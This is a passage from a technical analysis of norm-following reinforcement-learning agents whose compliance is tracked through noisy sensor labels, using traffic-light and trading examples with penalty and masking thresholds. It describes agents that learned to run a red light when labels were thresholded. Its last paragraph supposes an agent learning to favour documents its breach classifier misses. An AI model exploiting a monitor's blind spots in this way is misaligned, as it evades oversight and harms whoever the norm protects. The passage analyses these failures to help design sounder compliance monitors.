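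The traffic light task comes closest to testing a norm, since running the red light saves time and the penalty comes later. The agents that reversed through the junction used thresholded labels. After such a crossing, the estimated automaton state was the same as after a lawful one, which probably made it hard for the agent to connect the later penalty with the crossing. Agents that predicted the automaton state from the history did about as well as agents with the true labels, but the predicting agents' penalties during training also came from the true labels.

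### Missed breaches and false sanctions

When a delivery robot tracks whether it has the coffee, a false positive and a false negative may be about equally bad. When a system tracks whether a norm has been breached, one error is usually more serious than the other. A missed breach harms whoever the norm protects, while a false alarm stops or punishes a lawful act. The rest of this analysis applies the methods above to the trader and does not come from the papers.

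Take the example in which buying now gains 10 and waiting is worth 4.64, and suppose this holds whether or not a ban is in force. If the probability of a ban is *b* and an auditor later penalizes every real breach by *c*, then buying is worth 10 − bc. The agent waits only if

b > 5.36 / c.

The penalty therefore determines how much risk of a breach the agent accepts:

| Penalty | The agent waits if the probability of a ban is above |
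|---|---|
| 6 | 89% |
| 10.7 | 50% |
| 53.6 | 10% |
| 536 | 1% |

A penalty of 6 was enough to stop the agent from buying during a ban when it knew the automaton state. After the first step of the two-step example, when the probability of a ban is 69%, the agent buys despite that penalty. A penalty of 53.6 makes the agent much more careful but also reduces lawful trading. When the probability of a ban is just above 10%, nearly nine in ten of the purchases the agent forgoes would have been lawful.

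A mask should block a purchase when blocking does less harm on average than allowing it. If *b* is the probability of a ban, *H* the harm from a breach, and *L* the loss from blocking a lawful purchase, this holds when bH > (1 − b)L, or equivalently when b > L / (L + H). The usual threshold of 50% is right only if the two errors are equally bad. With *L* at 5.36 and *H* at 100, the mask should block purchases whenever the probability of a ban is above 5.1%. In the two-step example, it would keep blocking them even after the feed had reported publication, because the probability of a ban was still 12%. The bank would need a second source to confirm the news before the mask allowed purchases.

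If no auditor finds out the truth, the penalty has to depend on the belief. Prob-IRM and *RM-VLM* both compute rewards this way. If the probability of a ban is 69%, a penalty of 6 for a purchase becomes an expected penalty of 4.15. If the probabilities are accurate, the agent has the same average incentive as if only real breaches received the full penalty. But a lawful purchase made at that probability also receives the 4.15 penalty, so a compliance department should not treat such a number as a finding that the agent broke the rule.

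*RM-VLM* can correct earlier rewards because the reward at each step is the change in the expected total so far. If the machine has a separate state for *violated* and new evidence raises the probability of a breach from 69% to 95%, the agent loses another 1.55. If the evidence clears the agent, it gets the 4.15 back. Prob-IRM cannot make such corrections because, under independent updating, the probability of a final state such as *violated* can rise but never fall, so it accumulates over a long run.

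All of these calculations depend on knowing how often the sensors are wrong. *RM-VLM* tested the effect of assuming the wrong error rate on a grid task in which the agent had to visit six objects in a set order of colors. When 5% of labels were wrong, assuming half the true rate did no harm, but assuming twice the true rate reduced success from 52% to zero.

Underestimating the errors is also dangerous for a norm, because training can lead the agent to sources on which the sensors perform poorly. Suppose one in five documents is confidential, and the classifier does not flag the one the agent has read. With the assumed hit rate of 90%, the probability that the purchase is banned is 2.7%, and the mask allows it. If the agent has learned to favor a kind of document for which the hit rate is 10%, the true probability is 20%, nearly four times the level at which the mask should block the purchase.
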